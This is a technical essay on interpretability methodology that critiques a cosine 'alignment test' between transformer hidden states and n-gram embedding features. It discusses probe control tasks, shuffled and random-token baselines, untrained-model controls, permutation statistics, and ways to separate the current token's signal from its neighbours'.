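The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many values. A state with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. One token from a vocabulary of 151,669 takes about 17.2 bits, so beyond roughly 3,800 tokens there are more possible inputs than states, and some different inputs must produce the same state. This limit doesn't matter for the two or three tokens in an n-gram feature.

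They also built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the text from the hidden states, because states that differ between texts could in principle still be useless for recovering them. SIPIT works from left to right. Given the tokens it has already recovered, it tries candidates for the next one, runs the model on each and accepts the candidate whose hidden state matches the observed state. It uses gradients to guide the search, which keeps the number of candidates small. SIPIT recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, and every token in tests on compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

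SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden states at all positions of a layer, whereas the alignment test concerns what one state reveals about its neighbours. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *Rep2Text* by reconstructing a text from its last hidden state alone. They trained a small network to convert the state into a few vectors that resemble token embeddings. A second, frozen language model then generated the text from those vectors.

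This method recovered about half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages, scoring between 0.45 and 0.64 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap and penalizes both missing and extra words. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.30 for passages of 128 and 256 tokens.

Some of this success comes from the second model having learned what Wikipedia articles look like. In one example, it produced "films submitted to the 80th Academy Awards" where the original text was "submissions to the 37th Academy Awards". To check that the hidden state mattered, Zhao and colleagues paired each state with an unrelated text during training, and performance collapsed.

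The best layers of Llama-3.1-8B for this task were around 10 to 15 of 32, close to the depth at which Rizwan and colleagues found the current token hardest to read. The findings are compatible because Rizwan and colleagues used a linear map to read only the current token, while this task uses a far more flexible decoder to read the whole passage. By the middle layers, the last position has had enough layers to collect information about earlier tokens, but not necessarily in a form that a linear map can separate.

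Hidden states therefore almost certainly contain information about recent tokens. As Nikolaou and colleagues point out, when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. How accessible the information is remains open. One might be able to read a token with a fixed cosine, a linear map or a trained network, or only by running the whole model on candidate inputs. These methods can give very different answers for the same state, and a low cosine rules out only the fixed cosine.

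### What a probe may learn by itself

One objection to more flexible methods is that if a state determines the whole input, a powerful probe with enough data could learn any task that depends on the input, including tasks the model never solves. High accuracy might then reflect the probe's training more than the model's organization.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a comma. No linguistic rule connects the words with these tags, so a probe has to memorize them one by one. They define selectivity as

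$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Results from the first layer of ELMo, an older model that produces a vector for each word in context, give a good reason to prefer simple probes. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on real tags but also 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

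Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize tags.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag makes the task unnatural, since a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that performance on random tags depends only on the probe. Its prompting method reached 74.5% on such tags, although other tests had suggested that the method learned little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description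 Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states, so a task that takes the probe more effort to learn counts as harder to read.

Researchers still use control tasks, designing them around what a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. To rule this out, the study shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results still did better with the real labels.

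For lexical identity, however, the standard control subtracts what one wants to measure, because a probe can learn a random label for each word only if the hidden state reveals which word it is. Li and Subramani found low selectivity for lexemes and concluded that much of the high accuracy in early layers reflects surface correlations. That is a fair concern when testing whether a model groups "walk" with "walked", but high control accuracy is still evidence that the hidden state identifies the word.

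Control accuracy is accuracy minus selectivity. For Gemma-2-2B, it is 90.8% at the start, 55.8% at half depth and 60.0% at the end. Accuracy on even arbitrary labels therefore shows the same dip and partial recovery, which suggests that the dip reflects how easily one can identify the word form.

Probes for neighbouring tokens raise a different problem, because they can be accurate just by learning which tokens usually occur together. If "el" usually follows "Eiff" in the training text, a previous-token probe can learn to predict "Eiff" whenever the current token is "el", without any information from the earlier position. Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on the input embeddings, which provides a baseline. An embedding contains no information about the token's actual neighbours, so a probe's accuracy there shows how much it can achieve from co-occurrence alone, and only the improvement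 in later layers can come from attention.

The amount of training data matters too. A probe with a separate row for every vocabulary entry needs 131 million weights for Llama-2-7b and would need 621 million for Qwen3-8B. Many tokens never appear in a sample of 428,000, so their rows can't be learned. Rizwan and colleagues' probe avoids much of this problem by keeping the input embeddings fixed. At a width of 4,096 it has about 17 million weights, and the map it learns from common tokens can also work for rare ones.

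The cosine in the alignment test has no trained weights, so it can't memorize labels or learn which tokens tend to occur together, and nobody can tune it to get a positive result. This is its main advantage over a probe. If matching features score higher than mismatched ones, the difference must come from the model's own vectors, though it may reflect a coarse property such as token frequency. But a small difference has no clear meaning, because a simple rotation could have lowered the cosine while leaving the token fully readable.

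## What shuffled and random-token baselines can rule out

Real features could score higher than mismatched ones because of word identity, word frequency, the topic of the text or the design of the network. How one builds the mismatched features determines which of these explanations remain possible.

A control keeps some properties of the real data and destroys others. If the real features score clearly higher than the control, that rules out any explanation that relies only on properties the control keeps, because such an explanation predicts that the control will score just as high. The gap doesn't count against an explanation that relies on a property the control destroys, because that explanation also predicts a gap. Qu and colleagues, for example, want to check that the cosine reflects aligned structure "rather than a generic embedding prior". Uniformly drawn random tokens can rule out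 a prior that favours all embeddings equally, but not one that favours common words.

### Eight controls on one sentence

In the five-token text "the cat saw the dog", with a window of two, the real feature at "dog" is the average of "the" and "dog". The table gives an example of what each control would compare with the hidden state at "dog".

| Control | Example feature | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
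| Permute finished features | cat + saw | Topic, token frequencies, real word pairs | Match between feature and position |
| Shuffle tokens, then rebuild features | dog + cat | Topic, token frequencies | Match with position, real word pairs |
| Shuffle within the window | dog + the | Everything | Nothing |
| Shuffle the input and rerun the model | saw + dog, with a new hidden state | The words, match between feature and position | Phrases and grammar |
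| Uniform random tokens | lattice + Oslo | Averaging, directions common to all embeddings | Frequencies, topic, match with position |
| Frequency-matched random tokens | of + house | Token frequencies | Topic, word identity, match with position |
| Windows from another document | interest + rates | Typical frequencies, real word pairs | Topic, match with position |
| Untrained model of the same design | the + dog, with random embeddings | The text, the architecture | Everything learned in training |

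Shuffling within the window doesn't change the average, which doesn't depend on order. The gap between the original and shuffled windows is therefore exactly zero for every model and every text, so it can't be evidence that the model is insensitive to word order.

Permuting features and shuffling tokens should give nearly the same score, even though only shuffling tokens breaks up real word pairs. If we used dot products instead of cosines, permuting the features would pair each hidden state, on average, with the mean feature of the text, and shuffling the tokens would pair it with the mean token embedding. These are the same vector, apart from the zero padding at the start. Cosines can differ slightly because they divide by the length of each average, and the average of "the" and "dog" may have a different length than the average of "dog" and "cat". Comparing the two shuffles is therefore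 a poor test of whether real phrases matter, which would require running the model on the shuffled text.

### Separating frequency, topic and position

Let $R$ be the score for uniform random tokens, $F$ the score for frequency-matched ones, $D$ the score for windows from other documents, and $S$ the score for shuffled features from the same text. The actual score $A$ is then

$$A = R + (F-R) + (D-F) + (S-D) + (A-S)$$

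At layer 2 of Qwen3-8B, $R$ is 0.014 and $A-S$ is 0.140. The three middle terms add up to 0.158, but we can't tell how much each contributes without $F$ and $D$.

$F-R$ measures the effect of token frequency. "The" makes up around 5% of English text, so about one two-token window in ten contains it. When tokens are drawn uniformly from Qwen3's vocabulary, only about one window in 76,000 contains it. Any direction that common tokens share is therefore almost absent from the uniform control.

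$D-F$ is the effect of using real word pairs instead of independent draws. It should be close to zero if the other documents are typical of the corpus that supplied the frequencies, by the same argument as for the two shuffles.

$S-D$ reflects both topic and repeated words. In the example sentence, three of the four wrong features for "dog" contain "the", which is also in the right one. Repetition raises the shuffled score and so shrinks the position-dependent gap, which means it can't explain that gap. It probably explains little of the 0.158 in $S-D$ either, at least in ordinary prose. Suppose two random positions hold the same token 1% of the time. Two windows of two tokens can match in four ways, so about 4% of wrong features share a token with the right one. Even if each match raised the score by 0.298, the full difference between actual and random features, repetition would contribute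 only 0.012. It would contribute more in code, which repeats brackets and variable names.

If the shuffle stays within one text, a constant offset, the overall mix of frequencies, the topic of the text and repeated words can't fully explain the gap $A-S$. A change of subject within the text still could. For example, a recipe may list ingredients and then give instructions, and shuffling the whole recipe would often pair one part with the other. Shuffling only within stretches of, say, 50 tokens preserves more of the local subject.

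Nor does the gap rule out an effect of frequency at each position. In the earlier example, a single coordinate that distinguishes common from rare tokens produced a gap of 0.14. Random tokens with the right overall frequencies would not remove it, because a common token would often land where the text has a rare one. Frequency matching has to work position by position:

1. Count how often each token occurs in a large corpus, and sort the vocabulary into groups of similar frequency.
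2. Replace each token of the text with a random token from its own group, using the same replacement throughout so that repeated tokens stay repeated.
3. Rebuild the features from the replacements, and compare them with the original hidden states at the same positions.

"The cat saw the dog" might become "of house ran of tree", which keeps common and rare tokens in the same places but changes the words. If frequency alone caused the gap of 0.14, these control features would score as high as the real ones. The groups could also separate whole words from word fragments, or capitalized tokens from others, since embeddings may encode these properties too. Alibaba has not published Qwen3's training data, so the token counts would have to come from another corpus and the matching would be approximate.

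Neither of the controls that Qu and colleagues used is enough alone, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, the actual score is 0.312 and the random-token score is 0.014, as at layer 2, but the shuffled score is also 0.312. The gap between the actual and random-token scores would be as large as the one observed, even though a hidden state would match any window from the text as well as its own. In the second, the actual score is still 0.312, but the shuffled and random-token scores are both 0.172. The position-dependent gap would be 0.140, exactly as in Qwen3-8B, but the rest of the score would be an offset that any tokens produce. Using both controls lets us tell these cases apart, but it doesn't establish whether the gap comes from position-by-position frequency, the architecture, or the current token alone.

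### The untrained-model control

The architecture alone could produce a positive gap, because a transformer adds its updates to the token embedding even when untrained. Suppose an untrained model has random embeddings of equal length, and its updates at some layer add up to a vector perpendicular to the embedding and just as long. As in the "cats" example, the hidden state's cosine with its two-token feature would be 0.50, or 0.22 if the updates were three times as long. Its cosine with features from other positions would be about zero unless they shared a token with its own feature, so even the smaller gap would exceed the 0.140 in Qwen3-8B. A positive gap is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about local patterns.

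*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls with random weights for interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "significant" brain responses, because they had deliberately run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Untrained networks can produce similar false findings. In one experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than random guessing. But at every layer, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

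A second version of the control randomizes the layers but keeps the trained embeddings. *Dead Salmons* used it to test whether Pythia-160m encodes the locations of places. A linear probe on the embeddings of the place names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the embeddings passed through the random layers, a probe on the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones at first, but the difference was clear by the final layers. Comparing the trained layers with random guessing would have led to the mistaken conclusion that they had produced information already present in the embeddings.

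The alignment test should include both a fully randomized model and one with randomized layers but trained embeddings. The first measures the alignment that the architecture alone produces. The second also keeps the learned geometry of the embeddings, including any direction that common tokens share. In both cases the result depends on the size of the random updates, which depends on how the weights are initialized. Rescaling each layer's random update to the length of the trained one would make the comparison fairer. The control would then measure how much alignment remains when a model adds vectors of realistic length that are unrelated to the text.

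A lower score in the trained model would not mean that it holds less lexical information, since useful updates can also bury the embedding. Cárdenas Piepereit found that the direction of such a comparison can depend on the measure. He compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, once with trained and once with random weights:

| Measure of similarity | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
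| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes (best fit after rotation) | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training made the models far less alike as measured by CKA and Procrustes, but more alike as measured by the ranking of neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this difference to a few very large activations in trained models, which dominate the first two measures but hardly affect the third. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to such activations.

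*Dead Salmons* also suggests random rotations, which take very little compute. In the alignment test, this would mean applying the same random rotation to all of a layer's hidden states and leaving the features unchanged. The rotation preserves every cosine between hidden states, including their anisotropy, but destroys any coordinates they share with the embeddings. The score would then be zero on average and typically no larger than 1/64. Qwen3-8B's shuffled score of 0.172 at layer 2 is about eleven times that, so the hidden states and embeddings share coordinates even when positions are shuffled.

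### Studies that scramble the text

Scrambling the input changes the hidden states, unlike controls that change only the features and still give the model normal text. With a window of three, "saw the dog" and "the saw dog" have the same feature and the same current token, so any difference between their cosines must come from how the model processed the two orders. Several published studies have scrambled text to measure other things, but none seems to have done so for the alignment test.

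Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, cut sentences into blocks of one to seven words and shuffled the blocks. They ran BERT and similar models on the original and the shuffled sentence, and measured the distortion at each layer:

$$\text{distortion}_l = \frac{\|Z_l - P^{-1}\tilde{Z}_l\|}{\sqrt{Td}}$$

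Here $Z_l$ contains the hidden states of the original sentence and $\tilde{Z}_l$ those of the shuffled one, with every coordinate standardized. $P^{-1}$ puts the shuffled words back in their original order, so the measure compares each word's hidden states in the two sentences. A value of 0 means the shuffle changed nothing. Two independent random draws would give about $\sqrt{2}$, because the squared difference between two independent standardized coordinates averages 2.

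Shuffling single words or short blocks distorted the hidden states from the early layers on, while shuffling longer blocks had little effect until the deeper layers. Alleman and colleagues conclude that early layers draw on short contexts and deeper layers on longer ones. In untrained models the distortion was flat across the layers, so this pattern comes from training. Grammar mattered as well as distance, because swapping two complete phrases caused less distortion than swapping two stretches of the same lengths that cut across phrases.

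This makes it plausible that layer 2 of Qwen3-8B responds to which words are adjacent. But unlike Qwen3, BERT reads the words on both sides of a position, and it adds a position vector to each word's input vector, so moving a word changes its vector before the first layer runs.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured similarity between models. They averaged each sentence's hidden states near the end of each model, computed the distances between all pairs of sentences, and calculated the rank correlation between the distances in two models. For 750 sentences, the correlation was 0.47 when both models read the original text. It fell only to 0.44 when one model read a paraphrase instead, but to 0.22 when that model read the original's words in random order and to 0.21 when it read a shuffled list of only the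 content words.

In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences did nearly as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases. Wu and Khosla think this suggests that early layers reflect which words are present more than their order. That may be true, but their method partly guarantees the result, because the average of a sentence's input embeddings is the same in any order. Before the first layer, scrambling could change that average only by removing punctuation. The small effect of scrambling one layer later is therefore not strong evidence that the individual hidden states ignore order.

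The drop in later layers is not a clean measure of word order either. When Wu and Khosla swapped who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", similarity hardly changed, even though the order and meaning did. Both versions are normal sentences, whereas complete scrambling also produces text that the models rarely saw in training, which may account for much of its effect.

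Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 300 words in short templates such as "Thinking of the following concept" and used CKA to compare how different models arrange the words relative to each other. One control scrambled the words of the templates, and the other replaced one of the two models with static word vectors, either Word2Vec or GloVe. Similarity between models was higher with the real templates than in either control, and the gap between real and scrambled templates grew with depth.

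The static vectors are a useful addition because they show how much similarity can come from a word's identity and the words it usually appears with, without any processing of the context. But the alignment test compares the hidden states with static vectors, so a high score could come from hidden states that have changed very little from their input.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, come closest to testing n-grams. They gave a model a written chain of reasoning for each question, scrambled it to different degrees and measured how often the model chose the right answer. In one set of 1,500 questions, the results were:

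| Reasoning text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Original | 84.2% |

Keeping the order within blocks of three words recovered 63% of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. Wang and Wei also copied hidden states from the run with three-word blocks into the run with shuffled words, and doing this at layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference in the model's preference for the right answer. The later words of each block mattered more than the first, which no longer has its original left neighbour. This is good evidence that models combine adjacent words early and that these combinations affect their answers.

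They also checked whether any text on the right topic would help. They retrieved Wikipedia passages that matched the reasoning's topic and approximate length, but these produced almost no gain. The alignment test could similarly use windows from another document on the same topic to separate the effect of topic from that of exact wording, which windows from a random document can't do.

None of these studies measures the cosine between hidden states and input embeddings. Distortion and sentence distances compare hidden states with each other, so rotating all of a layer's hidden states could remove the alignment without changing the sentence distances. A layer could also encode word order in directions that token embeddings hardly use, in which case alignment would be almost the same for ordered and scrambled text. The studies make it likely that Qwen3-8B's early layers are sensitive to local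 order, but they don't make it likely that the alignment score detects that sensitivity.

One could test whether recognized phrases contribute to alignment by running Qwen3-8B on normal and scrambled versions of the same texts and rebuilding the features for each version. If they do contribute, the position-dependent gap should be larger for normal text. If the gap only reflects tokens that remain in the residual stream, it should be about the same for both versions. One should compare the gaps rather than the raw scores, because unusual text may shift all the hidden states in a common direction.

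### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how often a random pairing would score as high as the real one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use such a test for similarity between models, and it carries over directly. Compute the actual score $s_{\text{obs}}$, permute the features $K$ times, and compute the score $s^{(k)}$ each time. The p-value is

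$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \geq s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible pairings. It prevents a p-value of zero, which a test with few permutations could otherwise produce, and keeps the chance of a p-value at or below 0.05 to at most 5% when the null hypothesis is true. The smallest possible p-value with $K$ permutations is $1/(K+1)$, or about 0.048 for 20 permutations and 0.005 for 200.

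The three-token example from earlier, "Eiff", "el", "Tower", has only six pairings, so we can compute them all. Their scores are 0.892, 0.723, 0.715, 0.634, 0.567 and 0.480. The real pairing has the highest score, which would happen by chance one time in six, so the exact p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p-value possible with six pairings, so three tokens can't give a significant result.

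The null hypothesis, that the hidden states have no relation to the features at their positions, is almost certainly false because each hidden state starts out as its token's embedding. In a long enough text, even a gap of 0.001 would be significant, so the size of the gap is more informative than the p-value.

Searching through layers also increases the risk of a false positive. If one tests 36 layers at the 5% level and no layer has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84% if the tests were independent. It is lower in practice because neighbouring layers are similar, but it is still well above 5%. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the search inside the test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also does this, applying each permutation to every layer before taking the maximum. The observed maximum is then compared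 with a null distribution of maxima. Qu and colleagues chose their two layers in advance, so their means don't need this correction, but a claim about the best layer on their curve would.

### Tokens are not independent samples

The ordinary permutation test assumes that every pairing is equally likely under the null hypothesis, which Gröger and colleagues call exchangeability. This assumption is reasonable for separate images or sentences but not for consecutive tokens, because adjacent windows overlap, each hidden state depends on earlier ones, and a passage stays on one subject for a while. Shuffling destroys this continuity, so the shuffled scores vary too little and the p-value is too small.

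Suppose the difference between a position's actual and shuffled cosines has a correlation of 0.5 with the difference at the next position, and the correlation halves with each further step. The variance of the mean difference is then three times what it would be if positions were independent, so a text of 3,000 tokens is equivalent to about 1,000 independent samples.

Circular shifts keep the continuity. Instead of shuffling the features, one moves them all by the same number of positions $k$ and lets those that fall off the end continue at the beginning:

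$$S_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\left(h_t,\, g_{(t+k)\bmod T}\right)$$

A circular shift keeps neighbouring features together, except where the end of the text meets the beginning. In the three-token example, the two possible shifts give 0.634 and 0.480. Averaged over all shifts, including the real pairing, the score is again the mean of the cross-position matrix, so circular shifts change the spread of the null scores but not their centre. One should leave out very small shifts because the shifted windows still share tokens with the correct ones. The method also assumes that a text is roughly similar throughout, which is doubtful for a program that starts with a long list of imports.

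Differences between documents are a bigger problem, and no rearrangement within one document can solve it. If tokens from the same document have even a slight tendency to give similar results, many tokens from a few documents are worth very little. For documents of $m$ tokens and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two tokens in the same document, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

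With ten documents of 500 tokens and $\rho = 0.05$, the factor is 26, so 5,000 tokens count as about 190. The simplest solution is to treat the document as the unit of analysis, computing the gap $A-S$ for each document and then using the mean and spread of these gaps. If all ten gaps were positive, that would be hard to attribute to chance, because the probability of ten fair coins all landing heads is 1 in 1,024.

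Scores for pairs of models also aren't independent when the pairs share a model. Hu and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for the difference between real and control contexts, but their test treats the scores as independent. Their 23 models can form 253 pairs, and each model would appear in 22 of them, so the p-values are probably too small. The effect is still large, since a randomly chosen score from real contexts was higher than a randomly chosen control score more than 91% of the time.

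Confidence intervals should also describe the gap between the actual and shuffled scores, not each score separately. A document that raises one score usually raises the other, for example because it contains many common words. Suppose ten documents give the means that Qu and colleagues report for layer 15, 0.137 (actual) and 0.084 (shuffled). Let each score have a standard deviation of 0.05 across documents, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. The gap would then have a standard deviation of about 0.022, and the 95% interval for its mean would be about 0.037 to 0.069. This interval excludes zero, even though the intervals for the separate scores, about 0.101 to 0.173 and 0.048 to 0.120, overlap.

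## Whether the signal comes from the current token or its neighbours, and why it fades with depth

Even a real gap between actual and shuffled scores can come from the current token alone. The n-gram feature always includes the current token, whose embedding is in the hidden state from the start, and the position shuffle removes both that token and its neighbours. We need to know how much of the 0.140 gap at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B the current token would produce by itself before treating the gap as evidence about n-grams.

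### What one token can score by itself

Let all token embeddings have length one and be perpendicular to each other, and let the hidden state be

$$h_t = a\,e_t + b\,e_{t-1} + r$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to both embeddings. Here $a$ is the amount of the current token's embedding in the state, and $b$ is the amount of the previous token's. The two-token feature has length $1/\sqrt{2}$, and its dot product with the state is $(a+b)/2$, so

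$$\cos(h_t, g_{t,2}) = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}\,\|h_t\|}$$

The score depends only on the sum of $a$ and $b$. A state of length one scores 0.312 whenever $a+b$ is 0.441, however that total is split between the two tokens.

If $b=0$, the score is the cosine with the current token divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The same calculation for a window of $n$ tokens gives

$$\cos(h_t, g_{t,n}) = \frac{\cos(h_t, e_t)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

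A state that carries no information about the neighbouring token but has a cosine of 0.44 with its own token would therefore score 0.311 on two-token features, close to the 0.312 that Qu and colleagues report at layer 2. A cosine of 0.19 with the current token would be enough to produce their score of 0.137 at layer 15. If their scores are for three-token windows, the required cosines are 0.54 and 0.24.

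This example is only an illustration, because real embeddings have different lengths and are not perpendicular. Adding a shared direction makes it more realistic. If any two different embeddings have a cosine of $\rho$, a state that contains only its current token scores

$$\cos(h_t, g_{t,n}) = \cos(h_t, e_t)\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Luisto found a mean of $\rho = 0.27$ in GPT-2, which raises the factor for two tokens from 0.71 to 0.80. A cosine of 0.39 with the current token is then enough to reach 0.312, so a shared direction makes the problem slightly worse.

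The shared direction also gives shuffled features a positive score. If a shuffled feature has no token in common with the actual one, its score is $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ times the actual score. At $\rho = 0.38$, a state with a cosine of 0.376 with its current token would score 0.312 on actual features and 0.172 on shuffled ones, matching layer 2. Rare random tokens that lack the shared direction would score zero, close to the reported 0.014. We can choose $\rho$ freely in this example, whereas the embedding matrix fixes it in Qwen3-8B. The example still shows that all three scores can arise without any information about neighbours.

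### Tests that separate the current token from its neighbours

The simplest test is to repeat the measurement with a window of one, which Qu and colleagues do not report. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the alignments for windows of one and two, the model with perpendicular embeddings gives

$$\frac{b}{a} = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{A_2}{A_1} - 1$$

If $A_1$ were 0.44, the state would contain almost nothing of the previous token, while an $A_1$ of 0.30 would put $b$ at 47% of $a$. The two-token score exceeds the one-token score only if $b$ is more than 41% of $a$, so a lower two-token score doesn't rule out a contribution from the previous token. The two-token score should instead be compared with $A_1/\sqrt{2}$.

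For real embeddings, we can remove the direction of $e_t$ from both the hidden state and the feature. Write $h_\perp$ and $g_\perp$ for what remains, $\alpha$ for the angle between $h_t$ and $e_t$, and $\beta$ for the angle between $g_{t,n}$ and $e_t$. Then

$$\cos(h_t, g_{t,n}) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta\,\cos(h_\perp, g_\perp)$$

This is the law of cosines on a sphere, and it holds for any three vectors. The first term is the contribution of the current token's direction, and any other contribution must be in the second. For example, if $\cos\alpha$ is 0.30 and $\cos\beta$ is 0.71, the first term accounts for 0.212 of a score of 0.312. The other 0.100 corresponds to a cosine of 0.148 between the two remainders. For a window of two, $g_\perp$ points exactly along the part of the previous token's embedding that remains after the current token's direction is removed. The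 remainders can still share a general direction, so this cosine needs its own shuffled baseline.

One could also leave the current token out of the feature and average only the tokens before it:

$$g^{-}_{t,n} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} e_{t-k}$$

For $n=2$, this is $e_{t-1}$. Neighbouring tokens often have related embeddings, since words that occur together tend to be similar in topic or grammar. If the embeddings of two neighbours have a cosine of 0.2, and the state contains only the current token and has a cosine of 0.44 with its embedding, then the state's cosine with the previous token is $0.44 \times 0.2$, or 0.088. This is more than five times the typical chance value, even though no information has moved between positions. A position shuffle won't remove the effect, because tokens from elsewhere in the text are usually less related to the current token than its real neighbour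 is.

Removing the direction of $e_t$ first takes care of this correlation. But an MLP at "el" could still guess "Eiff" from the current token alone, as a previous-token probe can, and add something resembling its embedding. A stricter control keeps the current token fixed:

1. Take an occurrence of a token, such as "el" in "Eiffel", and compute the cosine between its hidden state and the embedding of its actual predecessor, "Eiff".
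2. Find another occurrence of the same token with a different predecessor, such as "chap" in "chapel", and compute the cosine between the original hidden state and the embedding of "chap".
3. Average the difference between the two cosines over many randomly drawn pairs of occurrences, including pairs with the same predecessor, which contribute zero.

If the hidden state depends only on the current token, the actual predecessor and the substitute are two draws from the same distribution, so the expected difference is zero regardless of how the embeddings are correlated or what the model guesses. A positive average means that attention has brought in information from the context. That information need not come from the previous position. For example, the topic of an article about Paris could push the state towards "Eiff". Taking the predecessor and the substitute from the same document would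 reduce this problem.

### The score at different offsets

Another way to separate the tokens is to pair each hidden state with the feature $k$ positions away, as in the earlier circular shifts but without wrapping round the end of the text. With a window of two, the feature at $k=-1$ contains the two tokens before the current one, and the feature at $k=+1$ contains the current token and the next. The table shows the scores that perpendicular embeddings would give for four states of length one that all score 0.31 at $k=0$.

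| Contents of the state | $a$ | $b$ | $k=-1$ | $k=0$ | $k=+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mostly the current token | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Both tokens equally | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Previous token only | 0 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

If the state contains only its current token, the feature from the next position scores as high as the feature from the state's own position, even though half of it is a token the model has not yet read. With a window of three, the score would be the same at offsets of 0, 1 and 2. Averaging the cross-position matrices of Qu and colleagues by distance, as suggested earlier, would give the score at each offset without running the model again.

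Correlated embeddings blur this pattern, but comparing how well hidden states match the previous and next tokens provides a check. The average cosine between a token's embedding and its predecessor's is the same as the average with its successor's, apart from the ends of the text, because both averages cover the same adjacent pairs. If the hidden states contained only their current tokens, all in the same proportion, they would therefore match the previous and next tokens equally well on average. A higher score for the previous token would suggest that attention had copied something. This comparison becomes less reliable in deeper layers, where the state may start to resemble the token the model predicts next.

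The module's own tests of window size also don't show whether the signal comes from the current token or its neighbours. Qu and colleagues tried single windows of two, three and four tokens with Qwen3-1.7B, and the average over six benchmarks was between 60.0 and 60.3 each time. They report no result for a window of one, which would only strengthen the current token's own embedding.

### How information about a neighbour arrives

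Many language models have previous-token heads, attention heads that attend mostly to the token one position back. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into many simple pieces and identified the pieces that mattered for each input. One head put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others in the same layer also attended to recent tokens.

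Much of this behaviour depended on two pieces, one that helps determine where a position attends and one that helps determine which positions receive attention. They mattered on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, so the model attends to earlier tokens almost all the time. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly.

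The alignment test depends on the form in which these heads deliver the information. If we ignore normalization and whatever earlier layers have added at the previous position, a head with attention weight $\omega$ on that position adds

$$\omega\,W_O W_V\,e_{t-1}$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out the residual stream of a small model in this way. After two heads it is a sum of eight terms, four token embeddings and four position vectors. The current token's embedding appears unchanged, while each embedding from another position has passed through the matrices of the heads that carried it, which place it in a different part of the space.

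Only the part of the result that still points along $e_{t-1}$ contributes to $b$. For example, suppose a hidden state in a 4,096-dimensional model has length 10 and a head's update has length 5. An update along the previous token's original embedding adds 0.35 to the two-token score, while one in a direction unrelated to that embedding typically changes the score by only about 0.006, up or down.

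Storing the previous token in new directions, separate from those of the current token, also preserves their order. If the model stored both tokens in the same coordinates with equal weights, "Eiff, el" and "el, Eiff" would leave the same sum in the hidden state, and later layers would need other information to recover the order.

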